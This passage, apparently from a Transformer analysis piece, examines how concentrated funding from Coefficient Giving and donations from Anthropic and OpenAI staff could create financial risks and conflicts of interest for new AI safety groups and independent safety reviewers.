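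Resolution plans to follow this order. Its founders intend to raise larger sums from several sources after showing that their partly automated research works. The plan suits them because five donors would probably have taken much longer than six weeks to agree on $160 million. But even if the research succeeds, other donors may prefer to support a smaller group if they think Coefficient Giving will pay for any expansion.

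Founders also have to be able to believe a funder's commitment. A founder with a five-year grant can spend much less time fundraising than one with an annual grant that the funder says it will probably renew, but the longer grant makes it harder for the funder to leave if the new group does poorly. Putting conditions on part of the money can reduce this problem, but each condition gives the founder another reason to worry about the funder's opinion.

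A dominant funder can support work that others would find too expensive or too strange. Critics of concentrated funding should compare it both with what would happen if that donor gave less and with an ideal world of many generous donors. The better remedy is for others to give more, as Coefficient Giving has asked them to do.

### Donations from AI company staff

Such donors may soon come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer reported in early 2026 that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Their pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation of $380 billion and Forbes' estimate of their shares. Other employees have made pledges too.

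Berger told Smith in September that if both companies go public and donors spend a tenth of the resulting charitable assets each year, annual American giving would rise by roughly $40 billion. That total covers all causes, and AI safety may receive only a small part. He said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are many separate individuals.

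Many new donors could give founders many more chances at funding if they decide independently, but they may rely on the same few advisers. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's co-founders. Berger denies that his organization is "the Anthropic Foundation". But if most of the new donors follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, founders it rejects will gain little from having more donors.

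New donors from AI companies would also share a financial risk, like the donors in the five-donor example. A fall in the companies' share prices could lead hundreds of donors to reduce their giving at once. The field already faces some of this risk because Tallinn and Moskovitz have invested in Anthropic. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations."

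This arrangement has some merit. If AI companies grow quickly, the dangers will probably grow too, and donors will have more money to spend on safety. If the companies fail, safety groups may have less to do. But share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as competition or higher interest rates, and researchers who lose their jobs cannot wait for the market to recover. New groups should be careful about promising permanent jobs that depend on shares donors have not yet sold.

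FTX's failure is not a close precedent. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned shares. Grantees could lose future funding but should be able to keep grants they had already received.

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, pointed out that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. The requirement may therefore not remove the conflict of interest, since a nonprofit could own no shares in Anthropic and still rely on donors whose wealth depends on the company's success.

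Dependence on a few donors can affect a new group's work even if no donor makes a threat. If Anthropic staff provide $3 million of a reviewer's $5 million budget, its managers will know that a harsh report on Anthropic could lead to the loss of most of the group's jobs. Some critics also expect donors from AI companies to avoid groups that want to slow the industry down. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is not evidence of that motive, and Coefficient Giving could have had other reasons for refusing.

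Transformer has a related conflict because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and it discloses this. Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias, but a regulator relying on a safety review needs more protection. Donors could commit several years of money in advance through a fund they do not control, so that the reviewer would not immediately risk losing income over an unwelcome report. The reviewer could also refuse money from staff of any company it inspects. An established group with other donors can afford to do that, but a founder whose only funding offer comes from those employees may have to choose a different project.
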